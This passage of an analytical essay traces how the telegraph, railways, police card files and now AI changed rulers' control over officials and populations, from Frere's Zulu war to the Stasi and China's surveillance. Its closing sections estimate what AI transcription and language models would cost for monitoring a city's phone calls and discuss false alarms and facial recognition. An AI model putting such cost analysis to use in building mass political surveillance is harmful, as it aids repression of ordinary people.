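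In 1878 South Africa still had no direct cable to London. Messages went by wire as far as the Atlantic islands of Madeira or St Vincent and by ship the rest of the way. Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner, had instructions to unite the region's colonies, Boer republics and African states in a confederation, and he decided that the Zulu kingdom stood in the way. According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, Benjamin Disraeli's government did not want a war with the Zulus because it considered eastern Europe and India more urgent. In December 1878 Frere sent the Zulu king an ultimatum to disband his army within thirty days, and British troops invaded in January.

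The time limit was about as long as London needed to hear of the ultimatum and answer it. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, read out a telegram on 23 July 1879 that he had just received from Frere, dated Cape Town, 8 July. At fifteen days each way, a message and its reply would take about a month. The press got the news of the ultimatum before the government did. On 16 December 1878, an MP asked about the ultimatum after reading of it in a telegram from the Reuter's news agency, and Hicks Beach replied that he hoped matters were not quite so bad. In March another MP asked whether ministers would make arrangements at Madeira and St Vincent to keep up with the daily press.

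Frere therefore had both the motive and the time to start a war on his own. Joseph Chamberlain, then an opposition MP, said in the Commons that Frere had begun hostilities without waiting for the government's assent, a claim that Hicks Beach was "not quite prepared to endorse". In November 1878, Hicks Beach had privately told Disraeli that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could with one.

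Telegrams from a later campaign in the same region show how closely a government could direct a commander once it had a telegraph line. In 1897 the Cape Colony was fighting a rebellion in its far north, where Colonel Dalgety commanded its troops near Kuruman. On 26 May he proposed to come to Cape Town. Three days later, according to *Dalgety telegrams received and despatched*, the premier refused and ordered a full report by telegraph. If Bell and Robinson, who were also on the spot, disagreed with Dalgety, each of the three had to report separately. On 1 June the government, which now had the report, asked whether Dalgety would attack at once if it sent the reinforcements he wanted.

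Requiring separate reports addresses a part of the principal–agent problem that faster communication alone does not solve, which is that an official can misrepresent what others think. Dalgety could not present his own view as everybody's when the premier could receive two others the same week. The comparison with Frere is imperfect, because Dalgety was a colonel within one colony and Frere was a high commissioner an ocean away from his government. Their difference in rank, as well as the telegraph, may explain why Dalgety asked for permission and Frere did not.

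### Disobedience by telegraph

Hicks Beach was right to doubt that a cable would have been enough, because an official who means to disobey can ignore a telegram or cut the wire. Leander Starr Jameson, who administered Rhodesia for a British chartered company, did both. In the last days of 1895 he led about 500 men into the Transvaal, a Boer republic, to support a rising in Johannesburg that had not begun. The plotters there had telegraphed him to wait. His men cut the line to Cape Town but, by the usual account, mistook a farmer's fence for the line to Pretoria, so the Boers had early warning. Chamberlain, by now colonial secretary, had the high commissioner order Jameson back. The telegraph let his superiors disown him quickly, but when a messenger caught up with him he rode on, until the Boers forced him to surrender on 2 January.

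In China, officials used the telegraph to organise disobedience. In June 1900 the Qing court sided with the Boxers, a movement that was attacking foreigners and Christians, and declared war on the foreign powers. The governors-general of the main southern provinces thought this suicidal. Using the network the court had built to send orders to its provinces, they consulted one another by telegram, treated the court's orders as illegitimate and reached an understanding with the foreign consuls to keep the peace in their region. Sheng Xuanhuai, who ran the imperial telegraph administration, helped to coordinate them and urged them not to publish the declaration of war. A governor who defied the court by himself would have risked execution, but several acting together were too strong to punish.

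A ruler may also have to depend on someone else's telegraph lines. *Signaling Sovereignty*, a study of Ottoman Iraq between 1858 and 1875, finds that the telegraph helped to build Ottoman sovereignty there but also exposed it to challenges from British imperialism and new international rules. Britain was vulnerable too, because its early line to India crossed Persia, where, according to *British Empire Telegraph Map, 1905*, one break could cut communications for weeks. Britain made the connection safer by adding a route through Russia, its main rival in Asia.

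Officials could also be too obedient. The Russian post carried government letters free of charge, and Randolph quotes an adviser of Alexander I who blamed this privilege for the "excessive correspondence" that burdened every branch of government. Cheap telegrams made it even easier for cautious subordinates to refer every awkward question to their superiors. If a ruler has to answer them all, *t* grows while 2*d*/*v* shrinks.

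### Why cheap communication moves decisions upwards

The telegraph had different effects in these cases partly because it carried both orders and news. Being able to send questions and orders helped the premier in Cape Town, while receiving news helped Montgomery in Lahore. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) separates these two effects in modern firms. It argues that cheaper communication moves decisions up a hierarchy and cheaper access to information moves them down. It illustrates the first effect with ambassadors, who once decided matters as serious as war and peace and now mostly speak for their ministries, and the second with nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor.

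Their model starts with a worker who faces many kinds of problem, ranked from the most common to the rarest on a scale from 0 to 1. He learns to solve those up to some point *z* and asks a manager about the rest. Learning costs *a* per unit of the scale. Each question takes up *h* of a manager's time, which costs *m*. If *F*(*z*) is the share of cases that the worker can solve himself, the firm wants to keep this sum as low as possible:

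*az* + *hm*(1 − *F*(*z*))

The best *z* satisfies *a* = *hm* × *f*(*z*), where *f*(*z*) is how often a problem of rank *z* comes up. The worker should keep learning until mastering the next kind of problem costs as much as asking about it whenever it occurs. If *h* falls, asking becomes better for more problems, so *z* falls and managers decide more. If *a* falls, *z* rises and the worker decides more.

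An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. If *f*(*z*) = 2(1 − *z*), *m* = 1, *a* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2, the worker learns three quarters of the scale and refers about 6% of cases. If the cost of asking halves, he learns half the scale and refers 25%. The manager then spends twice as much time on questions, although each takes half as long. If the cost of learning halves instead, the worker refers fewer than 2% of cases.

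For a provincial governor, the cost of asking was mostly delay. The telegraph cut that delay enormously but did much less to help him understand finance, law or the local harvest, so it mainly lowered *h*. The warning from Delhi is an exception, since it gave officials in Lahore knowledge they could act on themselves. Bloom and colleagues allow for such mixed effects and assume only that each technology affects one of the two costs more than the other.

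The researchers tested the model on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers, who did not know their answers were being scored. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers combined the answers into an index of autonomy and matched it to a commercial survey of each firm's technology. They used data lines linking a firm's sites, which the paper calls intranets, as a proxy for easier communication, and enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a firm's records together in one system, as a proxy for easier access to information.

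Both predictions held for plant managers. Managers in firms with intranets had about 0.19 standard deviations less autonomy than those in similar firms without them, while managers in firms with ERP had about 0.19 more. These effects are modest. If the share of firms with intranets rose by 21 percentage points, average autonomy would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which the authors equate with the effect of a 38% cut in the share of employees who are college graduates. On the factory floor, design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for workers. Intranets were associated with less, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

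A correlation could arise because firms that already centralise decisions buy intranets, much as rulers who want more control buy telegraphs, so the researchers looked for outside reasons why some firms had the technology. For ERP they used distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the market leader, is based, since firms nearby adopted such systems more often. For intranets they used the price of leased lines in each country, which should matter most in industries that rely on them. Both effects kept their direction and became much larger, about nine times as large in one ERP estimate. The researchers suggest that measurement error had made the earlier estimates too small. But they concede that these outside factors predicted adoption less well than they would like, and when they used both together, the intranet effect was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that communication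 centralises decisions is therefore weaker than the evidence that information decentralises them.

The model also leaves out disloyalty. It assumes that everybody wants the same thing and that a manager delegates only because answering questions takes time. The principal–agent view gives a second reason for centralising: a better-informed superior has less need to trust a subordinate with aims of his own. Bloom and colleagues point out that on this view both technologies should centralise decisions, but ERP decentralised them. Accounting for managers' bonuses and promotion prospects hardly changed their results. But a plant manager who disagrees with headquarters can at worst lose the firm some money, whereas Frere could start a war. For a ruler with such officials, both reasons favour centralising, so the model probably understates how many decisions he will want to take back once he has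 a telegraph. The model cannot predict whether AI will centralise decisions, because AI could make it easier both to ask questions and to acquire knowledge.

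## How railways moved both troops and revolts

The telegraph let a ruler order a governor to put down a revolt, but the governor still needed soldiers, and before the railways most soldiers had to walk. Distance protected rebels because an army arrived late, tired and short of supplies. Railways removed much of that protection, but rebels could also travel by train, and the government depended on crews to run the trains.

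### How strength falls with distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding gave the effect of distance a name, the loss-of-strength gradient, meaning the rate at which force weakens with distance from its base. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, quotes his four-word summary, "the further, the weaker". In the simplest version, strength falls in a straight line:

*S*(*d*) = *H* − *kd*

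Here *H* is a side's strength at home, *d* is the distance from home and *k* is the strength it loses per unit of distance. Boulding was mainly interested in rival states, but Anderton and Carter note in *Geography and Technology of Conflict* (2012) that one home base could be a capital and the other a rebel hideout in the jungle or the mountains.

Suppose a capital has a strength of 100 and loses 5 points of it for every 100 km of distance. It can match a rebel force of 40 up to 1,200 km away, where it has lost 60 points. If railways halve the loss, its reach doubles to 2,400 km. The area within reach quadruples if lines run in every direction, but a single line adds only a strip of country along the track.

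Rebels can use the line too. If it only helps them travel outwards from their base, the ruler's reach doesn't change, because he must still beat a strength of 40 at the base. His reach shrinks if the line makes them stronger there, for example by letting men from separate towns join forces. If their strength rises to 70, his reach falls back to 1,200 km, and if it rises to 80, his reach falls to 800 km, less than before the railway was built. Such a rise is quite possible. If the rebels' supporters are spread evenly over the countryside and they can gather everyone within two days' travel, halving the travel time brings in four times as many people. Rebels can also tear up the rails, which returns *k* to its earlier value. One therefore can't tell from the formula who gains from a railway without knowing where the line runs and who controls it.

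Real strength is also hard to measure. According to Pickering, Boulding at first thought measuring it was difficult but feasible, but by 1989 he considered it "virtually impossible". Scholars of war still argue over the gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, maintains that anyone who leaves it out misjudges two rivals' relative power.

### Speed and capacity

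*The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest 1833-1914* (Pratt, 1915) reports that in 1830 the new Liverpool and Manchester Railway carried a British regiment 34 miles in two hours, a journey that would have taken two days on foot. In 1846, the year of a Polish rising in Cracow, Prussia sent an army corps of more than 12,000 men there by rail, with its horses and guns.

Moving a large army was harder. In the early winter of 1850 Austria sent 75,000 men, 8,000 horses and 1,000 vehicles by rail to the Silesian frontier. The journey of about 150 miles took 26 days, and the Austrians admitted that the troops could have marched there in the same time. They had single-track lines, bad weather, no plan, and too few staff and wagons.

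The time until the last man arrives is roughly

*T* = *d*/*v* + *N*/*c*

where *v* is the speed of a train, *N* is the number of men and *c* is the number that the line can carry in a day. The Austrians managed a *c* of about 2,900, so the speed of each train hardly mattered. In April 1859, when France was sending an army to Italy, the Paris–Lyons company carried an average of 8,421 men a day and kept its ordinary traffic running. But a ruler who wants 2,000 men to break up a riot can send them all in a day even on a badly run line. Railways were therefore most useful to him against a revolt that was still small, if he heard about it in time.

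### Hungary in 1849 and Poland in 1863

In the spring of 1849 Hungarian rebels were winning their war against Austria, and the Austrian government, fearing for Vienna, appealed to Ivan Paskevich, the tsar's viceroy in Warsaw. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Paskevich sent a Russian division by rail from Cracow to Moravia without asking Nicholas I, who was displeased. Nicholas had reason to want the decision left to him. *The Russian Intervention in Hungary in 1849* (Hidas, 1967) explains that Russia, Austria and Prussia had agreed in 1833 to help one another against internal threats, but that Nicholas refused to keep the promise once revolutions had put liberal governments in charge in Vienna and Berlin. Paskevich could have asked him by optical telegraph and, in clear weather, had an answer within a day. The railway helped Austria against the rebels, but it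 also let Paskevich act without the tsar's approval.

The size of the force is uncertain. Pratt writes that a Russian corps of 30,000 men, too many for one division, travelled by rail from Poland to Göding in Moravia in 1849. He also describes a division of 14,500 men, with nearly 2,000 horses and 48 guns, that travelled the 187 miles from Cracow to Hradish in two days, but he dates this journey to 1851. Hradish is also in Moravia, near Göding, and 1851 was a year of peace, so this may well be Paskevich's division under the wrong date. Pratt estimates that the march would have taken fifteen days, but at his assumed pace of twelve miles a day with one day's rest in seven, it would have taken nearly eighteen.

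The railway brought Vienna early help but did not decide the war. Most of the Russian troops who invaded Hungary that June, well over 100,000 men, crossed the Carpathian mountains on foot, and the main Hungarian army surrendered in August. According to Inventing Europe's *Cumbersome connection*, businessmen in Poland started the Warsaw–Vienna line, the first railway between the Russian Empire and its neighbours, and chose the Austrian track gauge so that it could join the Austrian network. The line opened in 1845 and was not built to crush a revolt.

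The line from St Petersburg to Warsaw did have a military purpose. According to the trade magazine RailStaff, work began in 1852, but a lack of money delayed completion until 1863, when troops used the line to crush a Polish rebellion. The journey of about 1,100 km took them about two days by train, whereas marching at the pace Pratt gives would have taken more than two months.

The rebels used the railways too. *Aleksandrów*, a chapter in *Shifting Lines, Entangled Borderlands*, is about the border station on a new line between Warsaw and Bromberg in Prussia. The Russian army and both governments used this line against the rising, while the insurgents smuggled weapons along it and disrupted the service. Smuggling continued after their defeat. According to a police report of 1868, a tobacco inspector at the station got Polish newspapers from a Prussian railway conductor and passed them to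 a conductor on the Warsaw line, who took them to a jeweller in the city.

It is hard to say how much the railway helped the tsar in 1863. The Polish rising of 1830–31, when Russia had no railways, lasted about nine months, and the rising of 1863 lasted longer. But their lengths are hard to compare, because the Russians had to defeat a regular Polish army in open battle in 1831 and were hunting small bands in the forests in 1863. Trains were less useful against these bands, which could avoid the line. Without the railway, the second rising might have lasted even longer or spread further.

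### Measuring both effects

*Railroads, Separatist Mobilization, and Conflict* (Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, 2025) is a statistical study of how the growth of the European railway network affected ethnic separatism between 1816 and 1945. The researchers used 73 historical maps to work out where each language group lived, then divided the groups' territories along state borders, leaving out the group that ran each state. For every remaining territory and year, they recorded whether a railway had arrived, whether a nationalist organisation made its first claim to autonomy or independence, whether a separatist civil war began, and whether the territory seceded. The railway data, collected by two French train enthusiasts, end in 1922 and leave out the British Isles.

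In an average year, separatism of one of these kinds broke out in 1.12% of the territories. The researchers compared how this risk changed in territories after they got their first railway with how it changed over the same years in territories without a new line. The first railway raised the yearly risk by 1.49 percentage points, more than doubling it. With a newer method that allows for effects that change over time, the estimated increase was above 2 points. The risk rose immediately and began to decline only after about fifty years.

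Because governments might have built lines where they already expected trouble, the researchers used a computer to simulate each state's railways. The simulation added the mileage the state actually built each year, but placed it to connect as many people as possible, ignoring politics and defence. The researchers then used these simulated railways to predict where the real ones would go. The resulting estimate was about the same size as the one from the newer method, but less precise.

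The effect of railways depended heavily on which places they connected. The risk of separatism fell by 0.79 points when a group's travel time to the capital fell by a typical amount (one standard deviation), and rose by 0.34 points when travel times between the group's own members fell by a typical amount. These figures rest on stronger assumptions than the main result, but they are consistent with the worked example above, in which a line to the capital helps the ruler and local lines help the rebels. The researchers suggest that early lines in outlying regions mostly connected local people with one another. Railways raised the risk most among large minorities and in poor states that collected little tax, many of them in the Russian and Ottoman empires, but reduced it among very small groups.

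The study is good evidence against the idea that railways simply pacified the provinces. It is weaker evidence that rulers lost power, because it mostly counts attempts rather than successes. A peaceful demand for autonomy counts as much as a civil war, and a government that faced twice as many movements could still have defeated them all. The estimated effect on successful secession was small and, with one of the methods, too uncertain to rule out chance.

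Africa's roads give similar results. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether a dense road network makes conflict less or more likely. Müller-Crepon, Hunziker and Cederman (2020), in *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel*, explain why counting roads is not enough: what matters is whether the government can reach people more easily than its challengers can. They express this as a ratio, which they call relational state capacity:

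*R* = (1 + *g*)/(1 + *c*)

In this formula *g* is the average travel time in hours between two members of an ethnic group, and *c* is now the average time from the capital to a member of the group. A low *R* means the group is well connected internally but hard for the government to reach. In an invented example, the group's members live 20 hours from the capital and 4 hours from one another, so *R* is 5/21, or 0.24. A highway that halves the journey from the capital raises *R* to 0.45, while local roads that halve the journeys within the group lower it to 0.14. If the government builds both, *R* is 0.27, only slightly better for the government than before.

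To measure travel times, the researchers trained a neural network to read Michelin road maps from 1966. They compared the results with records of armed groups and battles from 1997 to 2016. The thirty-year gap makes it less likely that the fighting had shaped the roads. Where *R* was 10% lower, there were about 1.8% more armed groups, 1.4% more battles among them and 1.3% more between them and the government. These effects are small, but *R* varies widely within a single country. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it is up to 350% higher in the west, near the capital, than in the eastern Kivu region, where militias have fought for years.

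Müller-Crepon and Cederman worked on both studies and used similar methods, so the African study is not an independent check on the European one. The African study also counts fighting where it happens, which may not be where the fighters came from. Thurston's *New Journal Article and Blog Post on Violence and Roads* summarises work with two colleagues on West Africa between 2000 and 2024, which found that roads attracted a disproportionate share of violent events. Militants there use roads for transport, attack them and block them at choke points. Some of the violence near roads may therefore have moved there from elsewhere, rather than arisen because the roads helped people to organise.

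### The people who ran the trains

The formula and measurements in these studies leave out the railway's own workers. In each, a line runs at a fixed speed for whoever holds it. Russian revolutionaries of the 1870s already knew that a long line was easy to attack. *Attacking the Empire's Achilles Heels* (Schenk 2010) covers railways and terrorism in tsarist Russia. In December 1879, People's Will blew up a train near Moscow that they thought was Alexander II's, but it was carrying his baggage. Railway workers could stop all the lines, while an attack like this stopped only one for a short time.

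Russian railway workers went on strike in October 1905, during a year of strikes and mutinies. The strike began on the lines around Moscow on 20 October, by the Western calendar, and halted nearly the whole network within about ten days. Telegraph and telephone workers in many towns joined in. Much of the army was still in Manchuria after a lost war with Japan, thousands of kilometres away along a railway whose workers were also on strike. No trains were running, so Sergei Witte, the tsar's leading minister, had to travel by steamer to see Nicholas II at his palace outside St Petersburg. Witte told him that he had to choose between a military dictatorship and a constitution. On 30 October Nicholas issued a manifesto that promised civil liberties and said that no law would take effect without the consent of an elected parliament, the Duma.

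The railway strike was one of several reasons for this concession. Factory workers, students and many professionals were also on strike, and the tsar's cousin, whom he wanted as dictator, refused the job. But the railway strike made a dictatorship much harder to impose, because a dictator would have needed trains to move his troops.

The government recovered within weeks, partly because the manifesto had divided its opponents. In December workers in Moscow began an armed rising and most railways stopped again, but the line from St Petersburg kept running. The Semyonovsky Guards arrived on it, shelled the rebel district and ended the rising in a few days. In January 1906 two punitive expeditions set out by train to reopen the Siberian line, where strikers and mutinous soldiers controlled many of the stations. General Meller-Zakomelsky came from Moscow with only a couple of hundred picked men,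 and General Rennenkampf came from Manchuria with a larger force. At station after station they flogged or shot railwaymen and telegraph clerks, many without trial. The rebel town of Chita surrendered to Rennenkampf without a fight in early February.

Such a small force could retake thousands of kilometres of railway because the workers at each station faced it alone. In October the strikers had been strong because they all stopped at once. A long railway journey needs the cooperation of every district along the way. If each of 20 districts has an independent 95% chance of letting a train pass, the train has a 36% chance of getting through. A punitive train reversed the strikers' advantage by bringing its soldiers to each district in turn. It still needed a driver, but soldiers could force one driver to work much more easily than the workers of a whole network.

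By 1917 the railways were failing even without strikes. *Railways (Russian Empire)* (Cvetkovski, 2014) shows that they carried more during the First World War than before it, with nearly 348 million passengers in 1916 against 235 million in 1913. But the number of working locomotives fell from nearly 20,000 at the end of 1914 to 9,200 three years later, and until January 1917 no single authority could decide between the needs of the army and those of the towns. Cvetkovski attributes the unrest of early 1917 largely to the resulting shortages. He adds that railway workers then spread news of the revolution from the capital, now renamed Petrograd, to the rest of the country.

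Nicholas was at army headquarters in Mogilev when the Petrograd garrison mutinied. On 13 March he left for home by train, taking a roundabout route to leave the direct line free for the troops he was sending against the capital. The same day Alexander Bublikov, a member of the Duma, occupied the transport ministry and used the railway telegraph to tell stations across the empire that the Duma had taken power. That night the imperial train stopped about 160 km short of Petrograd after reports that rebels held the stations ahead. It turned back and went to Pskov, where Nicholas abdicated on 15 March. The reports may have been exaggerated, and he would probably have fallen anyway, since his soldiers in the capital had changed sides and his generals advised him by telegram to go. But he spent most of two days at the height of the crisis on a train, unable to reach his family or the capital.

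Six months later General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, sent cavalry by rail towards Petrograd against Alexander Kerensky's Provisional Government. Railwaymen blocked the track with wagons, pulled up rails and sent trains down the wrong lines. The troops halted, strung out over long distances, and delegates from Petrograd talked them out of going on. Cvetkovski calls the railway workers' part in Kornilov's defeat decisive. Later the same month, the workers went on strike against the government they had just saved, stopping almost the whole network for three days.

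A government needs its soldiers and police to obey, but a railway makes it also need the obedience of thousands of civilians, spread along the track, whose skills an officer cannot quickly replace. The tsar's government had soldiers trained to run trains, but only enough for a few important lines. The more it relied on railways to move troops and feed its cities, the more it depended on drivers, signalmen and telegraph clerks. It could have ended that dependence only with machines that did their work.

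## Watching the population, from card files to AI

Troops who arrive by train can end a revolt, but a ruler needs fewer of them if the police arrest the organisers before it begins. The political scientist Minxin Pei calls this preventive repression. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), an interview with Mercy Kuo that shares its title with his book on China, he argues that it costs less than crushing open resistance and works better, partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. It requires the police to find out in advance who is planning what.

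Surveillance of this kind requires the police to identify a person, record what he says and does, retrieve the record when they need it, interpret it and act on it. The slowest of these five tasks limits the whole process. If censors can open 10,000 letters a day but can read only 500, opening them faster will not help.

### Passports and card files under the tsars

From the early eighteenth century the Russian government required peasants who travelled to carry written permission, and internal passports lasted until 1917. Newcomers to a city had to register their passports with the police, often through the porter of their building. But the passports had no photographs, so revolutionaries could live under forged or borrowed papers.

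In 1910 the Security Department, the political police in St Petersburg, set up a bureau to register new arrivals. According to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, it supervised the railway stations, 118 hotels and 406 furnished apartments. The department also employed detectives and undercover agents, and oversaw a secret room at the post office where censors opened mail. It had about 600 staff by 1917, in a city of more than two million people.

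Its card indexes let a clerk quickly find anybody on file by name, but to learn which suspects knew one another, he had to read and compare many cards. The tsarist police office in Paris, which watched Russian émigrés, had a similar index, and the historian Ben Fischer reports that its surviving archive contains 164,000 cards.

A card was of little use if the suspect was living under another name, so the police relied on informers, whose reports were hard to interpret. In September 1911 Dmitry Bogrov, an informer in Kiev, warned the police of a plot to kill a minister. They gave him a theatre ticket so he could help catch the plotters, and he used it to get in and shoot the prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin.

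Good information was also useless if the government could not act on it. Early in 1917 the Security Department reported that women queuing for food in the capital were close to revolt. The ministers could not quickly bring in more bread over the failing railways, and many soldiers in the city were unreliable.

### The Stasi's listeners

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had far more staff. According to Jedlitschka's *The Lives of Others* (2012), it had 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 citizens. The Soviet KGB had one for every 595. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports an estimate of about 189,000 Stasi informers in 1989, revised up from 174,000. The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans.

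The Stasi had largely solved the problem of identifying people, since East Germans carried photo identity cards and could not easily leave the country. It had also made progress with recording. The post office had to hand over all mail, and Stasi officers picked out letters from people and institutions under surveillance (Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt, *Schaubild Postkontrolle*, "Diagram of Mail Control").

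Department 26 tapped the telephones. Schmole, in *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* ("Tapping, Observing, Bugging and Marking"), describes how in the 1960s its staff listened through headphones and wrote conversations down by hand. Later, tape recorders started automatically when somebody lifted the receiver. By the end of the 1980s the department could tap nearly 20,000 lines at once in East Berlin alone. But its staff still had to play the tapes, often several times, to separate political information from talk about relatives. They typed up what mattered so that they could reuse the scarce tape.

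On one day in October 1978, a section of the department recorded 783 calls on fourteen lines between East and West Berlin. From these it extracted 33 pieces of significant information, including one plan to escape to the West, and 92 reports on people's mood and opinions. In the first nine months of 1989, the Leipzig district office listened in on 248,325 calls and transcribed 14,945, or 6%. The office in Karl-Marx-Stadt tapped 444,000 calls and transcribed 10,266, just over 2%.

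Most calls were of no interest to the police, so these low shares do not prove that the listeners were short of time. But somebody had to hear a call to find out whether it was of interest. Department 26 had more than 400 employees in Berlin and about 600 in the districts, roughly forty per district, and many were technicians. Leipzig's total comes to about 900 calls a day, in a district with more than a million inhabitants.

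The Stasi was also still limited in what it could record. East Germany had a backlog of 1.3 million applications for a telephone, with waits of ten years or more, so many private conversations never took place by phone. The Stasi could hide microphones in people's homes, but according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online Stasi archive, a radio or a running tap could make the recordings useless.

None of this saved the regime in 1989. The Stasi's Leipzig office was on course to listen to nearly twice as many calls that year as in 1985. The protest marches took place every Monday, so the office hardly needed the calls to learn about them. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the police and soldiers let them pass. By January the government had to dissolve the Stasi.

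### The cost of listening to a city

The Stasi could interpret more material only by hiring more people. AI lowers the cost of that work. If each of a city's million residents makes two three-minute calls a day, the police have 100,000 hours of talk to interpret every day.

A human listener can perhaps hear six hours of calls in an eight-hour shift, so the police need about 16,700 shifts a day. If each listener works five days a week, the police need about 23,000 of them, or 2.3% of the population. This is four times the share of East Germans who worked full-time for the Stasi in any capacity. At $10 an hour, the listeners cost $1.33 million a day.

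With AI, one model transcribes the calls, and a language model reads each transcript and writes a short note, assumed here to be 100 tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process, and an hour of talk contains about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens. The assumed prices are $0.20 per hour of audio for transcription and, for a small language model, $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. These are round figures for inexpensive commercial models, not any one provider's prices.

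| | Human listeners | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one day's calls | 16,700 shifts | 100,000 hours transcribed, 1.2 billion tokens read, 200 million written |
| Cost per day | $1,330,000 | $21,200 |
| Cost per hour of talk | $13.30 | $0.21 |

The models are about sixty times cheaper than the listeners, and transcription makes up nearly all of the models' cost. Even if every AI price were five times higher, they would cost less than a tenth as much as the listeners. The calculation leaves out the cost of tapping and storing the calls. It also assumes that the police can record them, which they often cannot do if people use encrypted apps. If a government cannot break, ban or replace those apps, recording will again limit how many calls it can monitor.

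At least one state has already collected calls on this scale. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers, and that staff spoke of "a million calls an hour". Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its services that September. The newspaper had reported in March that the unit was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that officers could ask it about people under surveillance. The 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War was also partly over the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance.

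### False alarms

Automated reading creates a new problem, because even an accurate model will flag many people by mistake. Suppose 100 of the city's million residents are organising a protest. The model correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The police get the names of 90 organisers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is an organiser. At four hours per name, checking the whole list would take about 5,000 eight-hour shifts.

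A second check with the same accuracy would cut the list to 81 organisers and about 100 others, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two models that read the same sarcastic remark may well make the same mistake. A ruler might skip further checks and arrest everybody on the first list. He would catch most of the organisers but have to hold more than 10,000 people, and their families would learn that staying out of politics does not keep anyone safe.

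Recognising a wanted face is easier than guessing at intentions. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the street in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts, a figure that excludes wanted people the cameras missed. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites a 2025 British government announcement that promised police forces outside London ten more camera vans to catch serious offenders using live facial recognition. The technology can find an organiser the police already know, but they need other evidence to learn who the organisers are.

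### Databases and arrests in China

China's Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998, began by making it easier to identify people and to record and retrieve information about them. Its first phase consisted of population databases, tools for monitoring the internet, and identity-card scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of a blacklisted petitioner, a person who keeps taking complaints to higher authorities. If he books a ticket to Beijing, the system notifies his local police, who send officers to stop him.

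Xu argues that such systems change how a dictator keeps order. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the dictator cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones. He therefore spends money on welfare and public services for everyone, which keeps the moderates from joining a protest even if it does not win over the radicals. Once he can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper. So better surveillance should lead to more political arrests and less spending on the public.

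To test this, Xu compared how spending changed in counties that got the systems early with how it changed elsewhere. About 40 of some 320 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, had completed the first phase by 2005. Counties with completed systems spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which allows for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more per county than elsewhere, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less.

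In the second phase, the government added street cameras in three waves of pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu matched this rollout with records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. The cameras led to about 0.1 more detentions per county per year. This nearly doubled the average of 0.13, but it is only about one extra known detention per county in a decade.

The results fit the theory, but both measures of repression are imperfect. Security spending also pays for ordinary policing, and the list of detentions, which draws on human rights groups' work, is incomplete. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more detentions than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of activists to arrest, or that citizens may have learned to hide, but the data don't distinguish between these explanations. Most of the equipment predates modern AI, so the study shows what a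 police force can do with good records and human analysts.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for comparing Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The request is not evidence that anyone built the system.

### Facial recognition and later protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. The researchers collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in the country between 2014 and 2020 from an international database of news events. They matched these with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public security contracts with firms that produce facial recognition.

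When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

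It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the police bought most where they had the most trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but is outside the police's control. Where the police had an average stock of facial recognition, weather that was one standard deviation better for protesting raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by roughly half, but cameras alone did not reduce it.

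Two further tests support the conclusion that the technology itself made the difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not weaken the effect of the weather, and neither did past unrest. But the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so police with more facial recognition may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI.

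*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper of August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Camera density alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, though some protests seem to have moved a few streets away. These are correlations, but they agree with the earlier finding that cameras do little until software can identify the people they record.

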